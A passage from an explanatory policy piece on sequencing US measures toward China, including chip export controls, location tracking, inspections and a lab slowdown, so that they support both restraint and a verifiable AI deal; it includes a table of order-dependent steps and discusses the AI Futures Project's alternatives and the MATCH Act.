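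An amnesty for smuggled chips mainly helps restraint, since it would make China's declaration more complete, though it would somewhat weaken enforcement. Bans on certain AI research also mainly help restraint. They would slow the leader at least as much as the follower, and inspectors would have trouble verifying compliance.

### Steps whose value depends on the order

| Step | When it could serve both plans | What could go wrong otherwise |
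|---|---|---|
| New equipment controls | Before Washington announces an offer | Chinese chipmakers stockpile machines |
| New limits on chip sales and rentals | After China refuses an offer, or with a waiver for inspected chips | Washington has less to offer, and Beijing sees only containment |
| Location tracking | After both countries agree to share the reports | Owners disable it or switch to other chips |
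| Large hardened data centers | After designers have planned for inspectors | Each side's progress disappears from view |
| A binding slowdown of American labs | After verification work is well under way | The lead runs out before anyone can check a deal |
| Limits on each country's stock of chips | After a reliable count | Nobody knows whether either side is complying |

The AI Futures Project lists two alternatives to its plan that involve the last two rows. In a "domestic-first" version, the United States regulates its companies enough to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, then seeks an international deal if other countries don't follow its example. That would require a long slowdown, which would outlast a seven-month lead. A mild domestic limit could start now, with a stricter one later. The other alternative is an arms control agreement that would limit how many chips each country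 has or adds each year. It requires less knowledge of what happens inside a data center than Plan A does, but even more confidence in the chip count.

Washington may soon have to decide the order of the first two rows. IFP expected Congress to add the MATCH Act, which would extend the ban on immersion lithography machines to all of China, to the annual defense bill. Passing the act before making Beijing an offer would prevent stockpiling and leave chips available for a trade. If the same bill also set strict chip limits without a waiver, it would remove much of what the United States could offer before anyone had proposed a trade.
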